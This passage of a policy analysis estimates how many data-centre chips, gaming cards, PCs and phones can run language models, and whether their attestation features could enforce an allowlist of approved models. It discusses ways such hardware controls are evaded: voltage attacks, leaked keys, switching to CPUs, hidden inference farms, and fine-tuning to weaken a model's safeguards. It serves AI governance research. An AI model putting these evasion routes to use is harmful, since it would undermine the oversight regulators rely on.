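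The newest chips hold an even larger share of the capacity for serving many users at once than the table shows. Li's analysis uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent tasks a chip can handle at the same time. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, each task has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory counts for much more than it does in H100e. One GB300, the top Blackwell product, can handle as many of these tasks as eight H200s. On this index, Blackwell chips have about 73% of the world's capacity and the TPUv7 about 14%, which leaves about 13% for everything else, including all Hopper chips and A100s.

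The index measures theoretical performance. When Epoch AI tested it with an open-weight model, Kimi K3, a GB300 ran at only about half the predicted speed. But even if the index overstates GB300-class chips by a factor of two and is accurate for all other chips, Blackwell would still account for about 65% of the capacity. A rule that covered only Blackwell and later chips would therefore reach most of the capacity for running agents at scale, but it would miss millions of older chips that are adequate for smaller jobs.

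### Who owns them

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that they held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining 24%, nearly 5 million H100 equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and many other buyers.

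Epoch AI's ownership figures are less certain than its sales figures. For Nvidia chips, it mostly combines the company's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates, and these sources can differ considerably. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, while Meta had said that January that it planned to buy about 340,000. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%.

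Nvidia reported that the five companies accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. The rest of its output is spread much more widely. Nvidia also reported that other customers had driven its growth, so the spread may be increasing. By contrast, almost all of Google's and Amazon's own chips had stayed with the companies that designed them, although Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic during 2026.

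This concentration would make a rule easier to introduce, because a government could reach 71% of the computing power by dealing with five companies, all based in the United States and with much to lose from breaking the law. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, and American companies commonly build data centres abroad, where the host government might object.

The owner of an accelerator is also often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, and so do thousands of smaller customers. A cloud company controls the firmware and the host computer, while the customer usually chooses the model. For some services the company also supplies the model and can remove one that is not approved. A customer who rents a bare machine can load any file, so to enforce an allowlist there the company would need either a check in the hardware or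 some way to inspect what the customer runs.

An allowlist would also affect a lot of work unrelated to chatbots. Meta and Google use AI chips for recommendation models, which choose advertisements and rank content, and many of these models now have a similar design to language models. Each retraining produces new weights, so the companies would need a new approval for every update unless the authority exempted recommendation models. An exemption would require the chip to distinguish them from language models.

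### What the chips can attest to

Most of the relevant security features in these chips come from confidential computing, a technology that protects a customer's data from the company running the machine. A hospital, for example, could process patient records on a rented GPU without letting the cloud company read them. Nvidia introduced this for its GPUs with the H100, and it works in roughly four steps:

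1. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware and records hashes of the firmware and certain settings.
2. A protected virtual machine on the host's main processor sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
3. The GPU signs the recorded hashes with a key unique to that chip. The customer's software traces the key back to Nvidia and compares the hashes with the values Nvidia publishes.
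4. If everything matches, the customer sends the model and data through the encrypted connection.

The weights arrive only in the fourth step, after the GPU has produced its report. A later report would not help, because the GPU would sign the same firmware hashes whichever model it was running. The attestation therefore does not identify the model or make the chip refuse to run it.

A program in the protected virtual machine could fill part of this gap by hashing the weights before sending them to the GPU. But nothing in the GPU would require anyone to run that program. Petrie and Aarne describe the same limit for protected software in general.

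Confidential computing can make an allowlist harder to enforce because it is designed to stop the cloud company from seeing what the customer is doing, including which model the customer has loaded. A company that could otherwise search its machines for known weights would have to rely on the customer's own attestation.

The features differ by generation:

- **Nvidia A100.** This chip predates confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia signs its firmware, but the chip appears to have no equivalent of the H100's signed report.
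- **Nvidia Hopper.** This was the first generation with the four-step process.
- **Nvidia Blackwell.** Nvidia has extended the encryption to the links between GPUs. This makes the protected mode more practical for large models, which have to run on several chips.
- **Nvidia Rubin.** Nvidia has presented it as protecting a whole rack of processors and GPUs as one unit. Few customers had it by the autumn of 2026.
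- **AMD Instinct.** AMD advertises firmware protection and hardware checks for its recent chips. How closely these match Nvidia's attestation is less clear, especially for the older models that make up much of the fleet.
- **Google TPU.** Google puts a security chip of its own design in its servers, and says that it can run its Gemini models on TPUs inside a protected, attested environment.
- **Amazon Trainium.** Amazon relies on Nitro, its system of separate security and management hardware in each server, which can attest to the software a customer's machine starts with.

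TPUs and Trainium raise a further difficulty, because the root of trust has to be outside the owner's control. Nvidia's chips are usually owned by other companies, so a cloud company that wanted to fake an attestation report would have to defeat Nvidia's protections. Google and Amazon design the security hardware, control its keys and own the machines. Their attestation can reassure a customer who already trusts them, but a regulator checking on Google or Amazon would need an outside party to hold the keys or inspect the hardware.

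The Nvidia chips with independently rooted attestation are also the most scattered, since most of the hardware held outside the five companies and China comes from Nvidia. Two owners hold almost all of the chips with less independent attestation, and a regulator could inspect both owners in person.

Operators have to switch on confidential computing, even on chips that support it. Nvidia and the large cloud companies do not appear to publish what share of installed chips run with it on. The share is probably a small minority, because a company running its own models on its own machines has little reason to hide the work from itself. Researchers have also found weaknesses in confidential-computing attestation, so a valid report is strong evidence of a chip's state but not proof.

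### How much of the stock fails each test

The shares of computing power below are estimates for mid-2026, based on the breakdown above. The judgements about the tests are based on what the makers have built into the chips, whether or not the owners use it.

| Test | Fails | Could also fail, depending on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | about 1% (A100) | about 8% (AMD and Chinese chips, where the evidence is unclear) and 24% (TPU and Trainium, if the owner may not hold the keys) |
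| Weight coverage | close to 100% as delivered | less if owners add software that measures the weights |
| Refusal | close to 100% | none known |

Between 1% and 33% of the stock fails the first test, depending on how strict the regulator is. The main uncertainty is whether to accept Google's and Amazon's control of their own keys, which better sales data would not settle. The 1% figure also understates the number of devices involved. If about a million A100s are still in use, they made up roughly 5% of all accelerators at the end of 2025.

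The failures on weight coverage and refusal may be easier to fix. Hopper and Blackwell chips, which make up about 66% of the stock, already accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. An update might therefore add a model check, if such a check can work in firmware.

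## Gaming and workstation graphics cards

Gaming cards are far more scattered than data-centre accelerators. Roughly 150 million desktop cards were in use in mid-2026, in homes, internet cafés and small offices. Perhaps 100 million had at least 8 GB of memory, enough for small language models, and about 4.5 million had the 24 GB that suits a model like Qwen 3.8 27B. Recent cards accept only firmware their maker has signed, but no gaming card appears to offer a way to verify remotely which model it is running.

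### How many cards are in use

Nvidia makes most of these cards but doesn't publish how many it sells. In a keynote transcript from NVIDIA (2026), Jensen Huang cites "hundreds of millions" of GPUs and computing systems that run CUDA, a figure that includes laptops and data-centre chips. Gaming revenue has also become harder to separate because, according to PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming*, the company now reports it within "edge computing", along with workstations, robots and cars.

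Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm, estimates quarterly shipments of desktop graphics cards. It puts them at 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 11.4 million in the first (Peddie, 2026, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). For 2025, it estimates 11.6 million in the second quarter, a 27% rise that implies 9.1 million in the first (Jon Peddie Research, 2025, *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25*), and 12.0 million in the third (Peddie, 2025, *Global add-in board market*). I-Connect007 reports 11.5 million for the fourth. TechPowerUp has figures for the first three quarters of 2024 and reports that first-half shipments were 46% higher than a year earlier. Figures for three quarters are missing and have to be guessed.

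| Period | Desktop cards shipped | Guessed part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 million | second half, 17 million |
| 2024 | 34 million | last quarter, 8 million |
| 2025 | 44 million | none |
| First half of 2026 | 24 million | none |

That makes about 132 million cards in three and a half years. Some have broken or sit unused, but many older cards are still running. Nvidia's GTX 1650, launched in 2019, was still among the ten most common graphics chips on the gaming platform Steam in November 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* (2026).

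Peddie's forecasts of the installed base have changed a lot. In late 2024 the firm expected 119 million cards in use by 2028, as TechPowerUp reported. Less than a year later it expected 163 million by 2028, and its latest forecast is 193 million by 2030. A range of 120 million to 190 million for mid-2026 covers most of this variation, and 150 million is a reasonable middle value.

### How much memory they have

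The best public evidence on graphics memory is Valve's monthly Steam hardware survey. In November 2026, 35.0% of surveyed systems had 8 GB, 20.8% had 12 GB, 17.1% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB, according to *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

These shares are unreliable. The 16 GB share had fallen by 9.3 percentage points in a single month. If that were a real change among 150 million cards, 14 million 16 GB cards would have disappeared, while makers ship only about 4 million cards a month. IT之家 attributes the shift to the spread of new mainstream cards, but they can't have spread that quickly. TechSpot attributes similar jumps to sampling noise. Users choose whether to take part, and the survey may reach more internet cafés one month and more home computers the next.

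Integrated graphics, which are built into the main processor and borrow the computer's ordinary memory, also complicate Steam's figures. In July 2026, HotHardware reported that 16 GB had become the most common graphics memory size on Steam, at 25.9%, even though the most popular cards had 8 or 12 GB. HotHardware suspected that the survey was counting borrowed memory. Sales figures suggest that Steam includes many computers without a separate card. Intel made 1% of the cards sold in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot, but 8% of Steam systems use Intel graphics.

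A change Valve made in early 2026 may have made this worse. According to PC Gamer (2026), Valve admitted that the survey had misread the memory on some cards. Valve also began reporting the memory of whichever graphics adapter had the most. On a computer with an 8 GB card and integrated graphics that can borrow 16 GB, the survey might now record 16 GB.

The figures from before this change are therefore a useful lower bound. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* gives them for November 2025: 33.4% with 8 GB, 19.2% with 12 GB and 8.1% with 16 GB. The estimate is then

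cards with at least X GB = desktop cards in use × share with at least X GB

The share of cards with 8 GB or more ranges from 60% (the 2025 figures added together) to 75% (the 2026 figures). The share with 16 GB or more ranges from 10% to 20%, and the lower figure allows about 2% for larger cards in 2025. The 24 GB share was 5.4% in October 2026 and 2.3% in November, so 2% to 5% is a fair range.

| Memory | Assumed share (middle value) | Low | Middle | High |
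|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 GB | 60–75% (70%) | 72 million | 105 million | 143 million |
| At least 16 GB | 10–20% (15%) | 12 million | 22 million | 38 million |
| At least 24 GB | 2–5% (3%) | 2.4 million | 4.5 million | 9.5 million |

Steam's sample could make these figures too low or too high. It includes gaming laptops, which mostly have 8 GB or less, so the true shares for desktop cards might be higher. But it misses office computers, which tend to have cheaper cards.

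A rough estimate of Nvidia's revenue per card fits a market in which few buyers choose the largest cards. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's full-year Gaming revenue hit a record $16 billion* covers almost the same period as 2025, when Nvidia made about 41 million of the 44 million cards shipped. The $16 billion comes to at most $390 per card, and less once laptop chips are subtracted. Nvidia sells mainly to companies that build the finished cards, so shop prices are higher, but the average is still low. Buyers' preference for smaller cards may be changing, since Peddie reports that high-end sales jumped in the second quarter of 2026 despite rising prices. His theory is that people were buying before prices rose further.

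Workstation cards, which Nvidia sells to engineers, film studios and researchers, are harder to count. They matter because they have more memory, with 48 GB on the RTX 6000 Ada and 96 GB on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The FPS Review reports that Nvidia's edge-computing revenue, which includes workstation cards, was $6.4 billion in one quarter, and quotes the company as citing "robust Blackwell workstation demand." If workstation cards made up a quarter of that revenue and sold for $3,000 each, Nvidia sold about 530,000 of them in three months. Both assumptions are guesses, but workstation cards could plausibly add a million or more to the number of cards with at least 24 GB. Peddie's totals may already include some of them.

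### Signed firmware, no attestation

Nvidia's gaming cards have checked firmware signatures since the mid-2010s. Nouveau, an unofficial Linux driver, has to use firmware files that Nvidia releases, because the cards reject firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. AMD's recent cards make similar checks. The owner of a modern card therefore can't easily replace its start-up code, which meets part of the root-of-trust test.

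Nvidia offers attestation for the H100 and its successors, but apparently not for its GeForce gaming cards. The gaming cards also fail the weight coverage and refusal tests.

Some gaming cards may contain security hardware that their owners can't use. The RTX 5090 uses the same chip design as the RTX PRO 6000, and Nvidia advertises confidential computing for the server edition of the PRO 6000. The gaming card may therefore also contain the circuits for attestation. Nvidia doesn't appear to have said whether it gives each gaming card the unique key that attestation needs. If it does, a firmware update might switch attestation on.

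Nvidia sells workstation cards partly on their certified drivers, error-correcting memory and tools for managing many machines. These features help a company look after its own computers but don't give an outsider a signed report. The desktop editions seem to offer a regulator little more than gaming cards do.

A check in the driver would be the easiest to add and to remove. Nvidia publishes the source code of part of its Linux driver, and in 2024 outside programmers modified it to restore direct transfers between RTX 4090 cards, which Nvidia had left disabled. A check in signed firmware would be much harder to remove. However, the voltage attack that Petrie and Aarne describe is a greater threat to a card at home, where the owner can try as many times as they like and no inspector will visit.

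### The case for exempting them

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an international agreement on AI chips could probably exempt consumer GPUs, even though the best gaming cards are, in their view, not dramatically less powerful for AI than leading data-centre GPUs and may be better value.

Their case depends on how hard it would be to gather enough cards in one place. They expect governments and large companies to comply mostly in good faith, because data-centre inspectors and intelligence agencies would quickly notice large-scale use of consumer cards. They also doubt that enough cards exist for a serious stockpile. The larger the share one buyer took, the more obvious the effort would be, and inspectors could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers.

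They concede that malicious users could still get small amounts of computing power from gaming cards, enough to run and fine-tune models (train them a little more for a particular purpose). They don't expect this to be a significant threat, because the same hardware guarantees would protect the weights of powerful models from theft. This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models.

### Large training runs

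The exemption looks sound for frontier training. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre GPUs were about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, and projects that the ratio will grow to about five by 2035. At the 2025 ratio, replacing 50,000 data-centre GPUs would take about 150,000 consumer GPUs.

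Cost would not stop such a project. IAPS puts the price of a high-end consumer GPU at less than a tenth of a data-centre GPU's. At $3,000 and $30,000 each, 150,000 gaming cards would cost $450 million and 50,000 data-centre GPUs would cost $1.5 billion. There are also enough gaming cards, since 150,000 is only about 3% of existing cards with 24 GB or more. But if 3% of new cards have that much memory, makers sell about 1.4 million of them a year, so the buyer would need about a tenth of a year's supply, and distributors would probably notice.

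The claim that too few cards exist is better supported at a larger scale. Replacing a million data-centre GPUs would take 3 million gaming cards, or two-thirds of all those with 24 GB of memory. IAPS concludes that a stockpile could support significant AI development but would not be enough to keep up with the frontier.

Slow links between cards are a further obstacle to training. A standard training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the weights, the latest corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 GB, or at least 22 cards with 24 GB each, and these cards have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia dropped NVLink, its dedicated connection between cards, from its gaming cards after the RTX 3090 generation. Counting both directions, an H100 can exchange about 900 GB a second with its neighbours over NVLink,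 while an RTX 5090 uses its ordinary PCIe slot, which carries about 128 GB a second.

To train faster, developers run many copies of the model on different data and combine their corrections after each step. In a common method, each copy sends

data sent per step ≈ 2 × parameters × bytes per correction

For the 32-billion-parameter model with 2-byte corrections, this is 128 GB. A 400-gigabit link of the kind AI data centres use would send it in about 2.6 seconds. A home connection that uploads 50 megabits a second would take almost six hours, and training needs many thousands of steps. Some methods help a great deal by combining the corrections much less often, but Aarne and Petrie still think that training very powerful models across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible.

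Moving all the cards into one building would solve the problem of home connections, but the building would be hard to hide. At 575 watts each, 150,000 RTX 5090s would draw 86 megawatts, before cooling. The 50,000 data-centre GPUs would draw 35 to 50 megawatts. Intelligence agencies search satellite images for unexplained buildings with that kind of power and cooling.

### Gaming cards in servers

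Nvidia's licence for its GeForce drivers has prohibited most use in data centres since the end of 2017. Large companies have good reason to comply because they depend on Nvidia for other chips. Aarne and Petrie say that a mix of legal and practical reasons keeps major companies from exploiting the price advantage of consumer cards. Smaller cloud companies nevertheless rent out servers full of these cards. A licence would do even less to stop someone who already intended to run a prohibited model.

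Gaming cards are also physically ill-suited to servers. The large ones are three or four slots thick, and their fans blow hot air around inside the case instead of out of the back. After the United States restricted exports of the RTX 4090 to China in October 2023, workshops there began moving the chips from these cards onto new boards with slim coolers that fit in a server. Some also doubled the memory to 48 GB, so one rebuilt card can hold a model that previously needed two.

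There seems to be no reliable public count of these rebuilt cards, but China clearly has many ordinary gaming cards. About 22% of the systems in Steam's November 2026 survey used simplified Chinese, which would correspond to roughly 33 million desktop cards if Steam represented all owners equally. Most would have too little memory to be worth rebuilding. IAPS expects buyers to have less access to the consumer market if the United States tightens its export controls, but that would not affect cards already in China.

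A server farm that only runs models avoids most of the problems of training. If a model fits on one card, 1,000 cards can each hold a copy and work on separate tasks, with almost no communication between them. At up to 450 watts each, 1,000 RTX 4090s would need up to 450 kilowatts plus cooling, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. They would cost $3 million at $3,000 each, and would be about 0.02% of the world's 24 GB cards, far too few to stand out in sales figures. A stockpile big enough for a substantial inference service might therefore go unnoticed, although one big enough for a large training run would be conspicuous.

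### When one card is enough

Many uses don't need a large cluster of cards. Someone who runs a 4-bit model on one 24 GB card can also fine-tune it there by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights take 16 GB. Training 0.5% as many added weights takes another 2.6 GB at 16 bytes per weight, which leaves about 5 GB for intermediate results. The fit is tight, but researchers showed in 2023 that it works for models of about this size. People can also use this method to weaken a model's safeguards.

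A model too large for one card can be split across several. The slow links between cards hardly matter if each card holds some of the model's layers, because it then passes only the results for the current token to the next card. In a typical design, these results are about 5,000 numbers, or 10 kilobytes, which a PCIe slot can carry in less than a thousandth of a second. The cards work in turn, so splitting the model lets it fit but doesn't make it faster for a single user.

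The open-weight model GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB at 4 bits. Twenty gaming cards with 24 GB each, or five RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards, could hold it and leave about 100 GB for conversations. Either setup would be expensive for a hobbyist, but a small company or a criminal group could afford it, and buying the cards would attract little attention.

Theft could also undermine the exemption for models that are not open. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that an attacker might need to compromise only one guarded device to extract a powerful model. If the attacker then published the weights, people with enough gaming cards could run the model without compromising any hardware themselves.

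Aarne and Petrie have two replies if small amounts of computing power do turn out to be dangerous. One is that governments and companies with far more computing power will have stronger models, which they can use to build defences. This is plausible where defence depends mainly on computing power, such as finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do. It is less convincing where a defence takes years to build or has to work every time.

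They also reply, on practical grounds, that a recall of existing consumer cards would probably fail, and that restrictions on new cards would do little to hinder malicious users while the existing ones remain in use. Recent progress in small models supports this, since old cards can run them. A check built into every new card would stop the uncovered stock from growing by about 1.4 million 24 GB cards a year, but the present 4.5 million would remain uncovered until they wear out, and gamers often sell an old card when they replace it.

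Aarne and Petrie also suggest a cheaper measure. Governments could put a small tax on general-purpose chips or fast networking to encourage makers to sell devices that, like games consoles, make it hard to run arbitrary software. A console-style card could come close to enforcing an allowlist, but it would be somewhat less useful to people who use their cards for video editing, science or writing their own software. A tax on networking would make gaming cards less attractive for training clusters but would not affect someone running a model on one card.

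## Laptops, phones and ordinary processors

Laptops and phones are by far the most numerous devices that can run a language model. By mid-2026, makers had shipped roughly 160 million PCs with an NPU, a small AI accelerator built into the main processor, and about 860 million phones marketed as able to run generative AI. Many older devices can run models too, because an ordinary processor is enough. Most newer phones and PCs can prove that their operating system or an app is genuine, but none of the standard methods for doing this shows which model weights the device is using.

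### PCs with an AI accelerator

The PC industry calls a computer with an NPU an "AI PC". The market-research firm Gartner (2025) put AI PC shipments at 38.1 million in 2024 and projected 77.8 million for 2025, or 31% of the PC market. It forecast 143 million for 2026, but memory prices then rose sharply. Gartner (2026) expects total PC shipments to fall by 10.4% in 2026 and no longer expects AI PCs to reach half of the market before 2028.

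Gartner's figures for 2025 imply a market of about 251 million PCs, so a fall of 10.4% leaves about 225 million for 2026. If between 31% and 50% of these are AI PCs, makers shipped 35 million to 56 million of them in the first half of the year, for a total of 151 million to 172 million since the start of 2024. The true figure could be slightly higher, because sellers stocked up early to avoid price rises. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) of the research firm IDC report that shipments in the second quarter were only 4.9% lower than a year earlier. But shipments fell by 20.1% in the third quarter, according to Lilly (2026) in *PC Shipments Plunge 20% Amid Warning The Worst Is Yet To Come*.

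Forecasts for AI PCs have tended to be too high. Gartner (2024) expected them to make up 43% of shipments in 2025, and the forecast in Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* now looks wrong globally. Omdia's *US PC Shipments Grew 1.0% in 2Q26* (2026) puts the US share closer to half, at 48.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

The presence of an NPU is a poor guide to which models a PC can run. Microsoft reserves its Copilot+ brand for PCs with at least 16 GB of memory, 256 GB of storage and an NPU capable of 40 trillion operations a second. IDC (2024) places NPUs that perform 40 trillion to 60 trillion operations a second in a "next-generation" tier, and many AI PCs fall below it. The NPUs in Intel's first laptop chips to include them perform about 11 trillion.

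For a language model, the 16 GB of memory matters more than the 40 trillion operations per second. Windows and a few open programs might take 6 to 8 GB, which leaves enough for K2 Horizon 7B (about 4.4 GB at five bits per weight) and a fairly long conversation. Qwen 3.8 27B takes about 17 GB, so it doesn't fit, but a laptop with 32 GB can hold it, with or without an NPU.

A count of PCs with at least 16 GB of memory would therefore be more useful, but nobody appears to publish one. About 250 million PCs are sold each year and they last five to six years, so roughly 1.25 to 1.5 billion are in use. If a third of them have 16 GB or more, that is about 450 million PCs, nearly three times the number of AI PCs. The one-third share is a guess, and anything from a quarter to a half seems possible.

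Expensive memory will slow the growth of this group, though probably less than it slows PC sales overall. Gartner expects memory to reach 23% of the cost of a PC's parts, up from 16% in 2025, and PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028. Those PCs were the least able to run models. Omdia found that US sales of PCs above $1,500 rose 36.8% in the second quarter, while sales of those below $699 fell 6.5%.

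### Phones

For phones, the industry's category is a better guide to which devices can run a model, because makers have had to add memory to hold the weights. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* (2025) counts more than 500 million "GenAI-capable" phones shipped by September 2025 and projects a billion by the third quarter of 2026.

That projection has held up fairly well. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts these phones at 36% of shipments in 2025 and 45% of a forecast 1.08 billion in 2026. That is about 450 million phones in 2025 and 490 million in 2026. TechInsights' *Global Pro AI Smartphone Vendor Market Forecast by Region up to 2026* similarly forecasts over 500 million for 2026. Adding a quarter of the 2025 phones and half of the 2026 phones to the first 500 million gives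 about 860 million by mid-2026. All are less than three years old, so most are probably still in use.

A typical phone in this group has 8 GB of memory, and the more expensive ones have 12 or 16 GB. A 4-billion-parameter model fits comfortably on an 8 GB phone, but a 9-billion-parameter model realistically needs a phone with more memory. Phone operating systems also limit how much memory a single app may use.

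Counterpoint Research says the extra memory keeps GenAI phones above $400 wholesale, and makers have started to reduce the basic memory in their phones to save money. Over 250 million older phones have received updates with some AI features, but the full set needs a newer NPU and more memory. Makers sold more than 360 million phones for under $150 in 2025, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *2026 will bring sharpest PC declines in over a decade*. Many of those phones could run a model with about a billion parameters, but not one that would concern a regulator today.

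Apple's own count is much larger, at more than 2.5 billion active devices (Apple, 2026), up from 2.35 billion a year earlier according to MacRumors' *Apple Reaches 2.5 Billion Active Devices* (2026). The figure includes watches and television boxes, and Apple doesn't break it down. In early 2021, iPhones made up just over 1 billion of 1.65 billion active Apple devices, according to iphonewalle's *Apple Now Has Over 1 Billion Active iPhones Worldwide* (2021). The same share today would mean about 1.5 billion iPhones, but Apple's AI features need at least an iPhone 15 Pro, released in late 2023. The 2.5 billion figure is therefore a poor measure of how many Apple devices can run a useful model, though it is a better measure of how many Apple could reach by changing its operating systems.

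### Desktops with large shared memory

A few desktop computers can hold models too large for any gaming card. A gaming card has at most 32 GB of its own fast memory, while in these computers the processor and the graphics hardware share one large pool of fairly fast memory. Nvidia's DGX Spark and PCs built around AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips have up to 128 GB, which they read at roughly 260 GB a second. Apple offered its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 GB, read at 819 GB a second.

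This design suits mixture-of-experts models. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 76 GB at five bits per weight and uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, so a 128 GB machine could write at most about 40 tokens a second. GLM-5.2 would need twenty 24 GB gaming cards at 4 bits, but it fits on a single 512 GB Mac Studio, a desktop computer that runs from a normal wall socket. If each token requires reading 20 GB from memory, the Mac Studio could write at most about 41 tokens a second.

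A rule that selects chips by arithmetic speed would probably miss computers such as the Mac Studio, which has only a few per cent of an H100's speed but more than six times its memory. Aarne and Petrie would leave computing power on this small scale uncontrolled, yet a single Mac Studio can run an open-weight model that was only months behind the most capable models.

No public source seems to count these machines. If 2% of the roughly 100 million Macs sold since early 2022 have at least 64 GB, that makes 2 million, and the Nvidia and AMD machines might add a few hundred thousand. The estimates overlap, since an AI PC may also have 16 GB or more:

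| Devices | Estimate for mid-2026 | Model size that fits at 4 to 5 bits |
|---|---|---|
| PCs with an NPU, sold since 2024 | 150–170 million | about 9 billion parameters with 16 GB |
| All PCs with at least 16 GB | 300–750 million (largely a guess) | about 9 billion or more |
| GenAI-capable phones | about 860 million shipped | about 4 billion with 8 GB |
| Computers with at least 64 GB of fast shared memory | 1–3 million (largely a guess) | from about 70 billion to over 700 billion |

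### Models on ordinary processors

A rule that covered only GPUs and NPUs would leave out the central processor, or CPU, which every computer has. Free programs such as llama.cpp have run language models on CPUs since 2023, and can usually switch between the CPU and the graphics hardware with a single setting. If a laptop's NPU blocked a model, its owner could run the same file on the CPU.

The owner may not lose much speed, because memory bandwidth is again the limit for a single user, and in most laptops the CPU, NPU and integrated graphics all read the same memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at five bits per parameter takes up 5 GB. Memory that supplies 120 GB a second would limit any of the three to 24 tokens a second, though a CPU may not get as close to that limit.

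Long prompts are where the CPU falls behind. Reading 32,000 tokens with this model takes about

2 × 8 billion × 32,000 = 512 trillion operations

An NPU running at a full 40 trillion operations a second would need 13 seconds, while a CPU that managed 1 trillion would need eight and a half minutes. A rule that pushed people onto their CPUs would therefore hinder agents, which read far more than they write, but would hardly affect short conversations.

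Servers without an AI accelerator can run much larger models. A recent server processor with 12 memory channels can read about 576 GB a second and have more than 1,000 GB of memory attached, which is enough to hold GLM-5.2 even at 8 bits. At 4 bits, again assuming it reads 20 GB per token, the processor could generate at most 29 tokens a second. Manufacturers sell more than ten million servers a year, most of them without accelerators, and companies resell many old ones cheaply.

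Extending the allowlist to CPUs would be very difficult. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplication and addition, as do weather simulation and video editing. The instructions a CPU executes don't indicate which program they belong to or what the results are for. Only software with access to more context, such as the operating system, could connect the arithmetic to a particular weights file.

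### What phones and PCs can attest to

Phones and PCs already have attestation schemes, which companies use to keep cheats out of online games and fraudsters out of banking apps. The schemes work somewhat differently on each platform.

| Scheme | What it covers | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Attest | the app's identity and a key on a genuine Apple device | files the app opens or downloads |
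| Android key attestation | start-up state, system version, whether the owner has unlocked the phone, and which app asked | files the app opens or downloads |
| Google Play Integrity | Google's verdict on the app, the device and the user's licence | files the app opens or downloads |
| TPM in a PC | firmware, start-up settings and the operating system's loader | most of what runs afterwards, unless the system adds it |

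Apple's scheme depends on the Secure Enclave, a separate processor inside its chips with its own start-up code and a key that Apple's software cannot read. When an app first uses App Attest, the Secure Enclave creates a pair of keys, and Apple certifies that the pair belongs to a genuine copy of that app on a genuine device. The app can then sign its requests, and its developer's server can reject any request without a valid signature.

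On Android, a protected area of the chip or a separate security chip creates the key, and a chain of certificates leads back to Google. The certificate also records whether the phone started with an operating system its maker had signed. The Play Integrity service builds on this. An app requests a signed verdict about the device from Google and passes it to the app's own server.

A PC's TPM (trusted platform module) is a small security chip, or a protected part of the main processor, that stores measurements in a set of registers. Windows 11 requires one, so most recent PCs have it. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next before running it, and the TPM updates a register:

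new value = hash(old value, followed by the new measurement)

Programs can add measurements to these registers but can't set them to a chosen value, so malicious firmware can't erase the record of its own start. The TPM signs the final values together with a random number from the verifier, and the verifier compares the values with those a clean start would produce.

The TPM records what it receives but doesn't block anything. On Linux, the operating system can extend the chain by hashing files as programs open them, and can refuse files without a valid signature. This comes closest to checking weights on an existing PC. But the owner sets the policy, and a program could receive weights over the network without opening a file.

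All of these schemes identify code rather than weights, so a chat app with a valid App Attest key has the same identity whichever model it loads. The gap could close if the attested code checked the weights. A verifier who knew that a device ran an unmodified operating system, and that this system hashed every model before loading it, could infer that the device ran only approved models. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, notes that existing techniques allow simple forms of model attestation.

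They also describe two more specialised mechanisms. In the first, the hardware keeps a permanent record of the fingerprint of every model it loads and when it loaded it. This would be close to what an allowlist needs, but a CPU has no distinct model-loading step, so it is hard to see what would trigger an entry. In the second, a verifier sends a problem that a chip can solve quickly enough only if the declared model is already in its memory. That could work even if someone had stolen the chip's key, but it proves only that the declared model is present, and a desktop with 128 GB of memory has room for a second, unapproved one.

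The keys themselves may not be secure enough. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial security designs to have important weaknesses when used for international agreements, because their makers planned for less capable attackers and were rushing to release new chips. In 2023, for example, researchers extracted secrets from AMD's built-in TPMs by disturbing the processor's voltage. Owners of modified Android phones have also passed Google's checks with keys leaked from other devices, until Google revoked the keys.

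### Locked phones and open PCs

Phones could be the easiest consumer devices to bring under an allowlist. Apple and Google control the operating systems on nearly all phones outside China, and an iPhone's owner cannot replace its operating system without finding a serious security flaw. The companies could require apps to load models through a system service that checks each model's hash against the allowlist. App-store reviewers could ask which weights an app accepts if it includes its own software for running models.

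An app might hide what it was doing, but any useful model needs gigabytes of memory. Apple already makes developers request a special permission if their app needs an unusually large amount of memory. Apple could grant that permission only to apps that agree to the model check, though large games and video editors would need exceptions.

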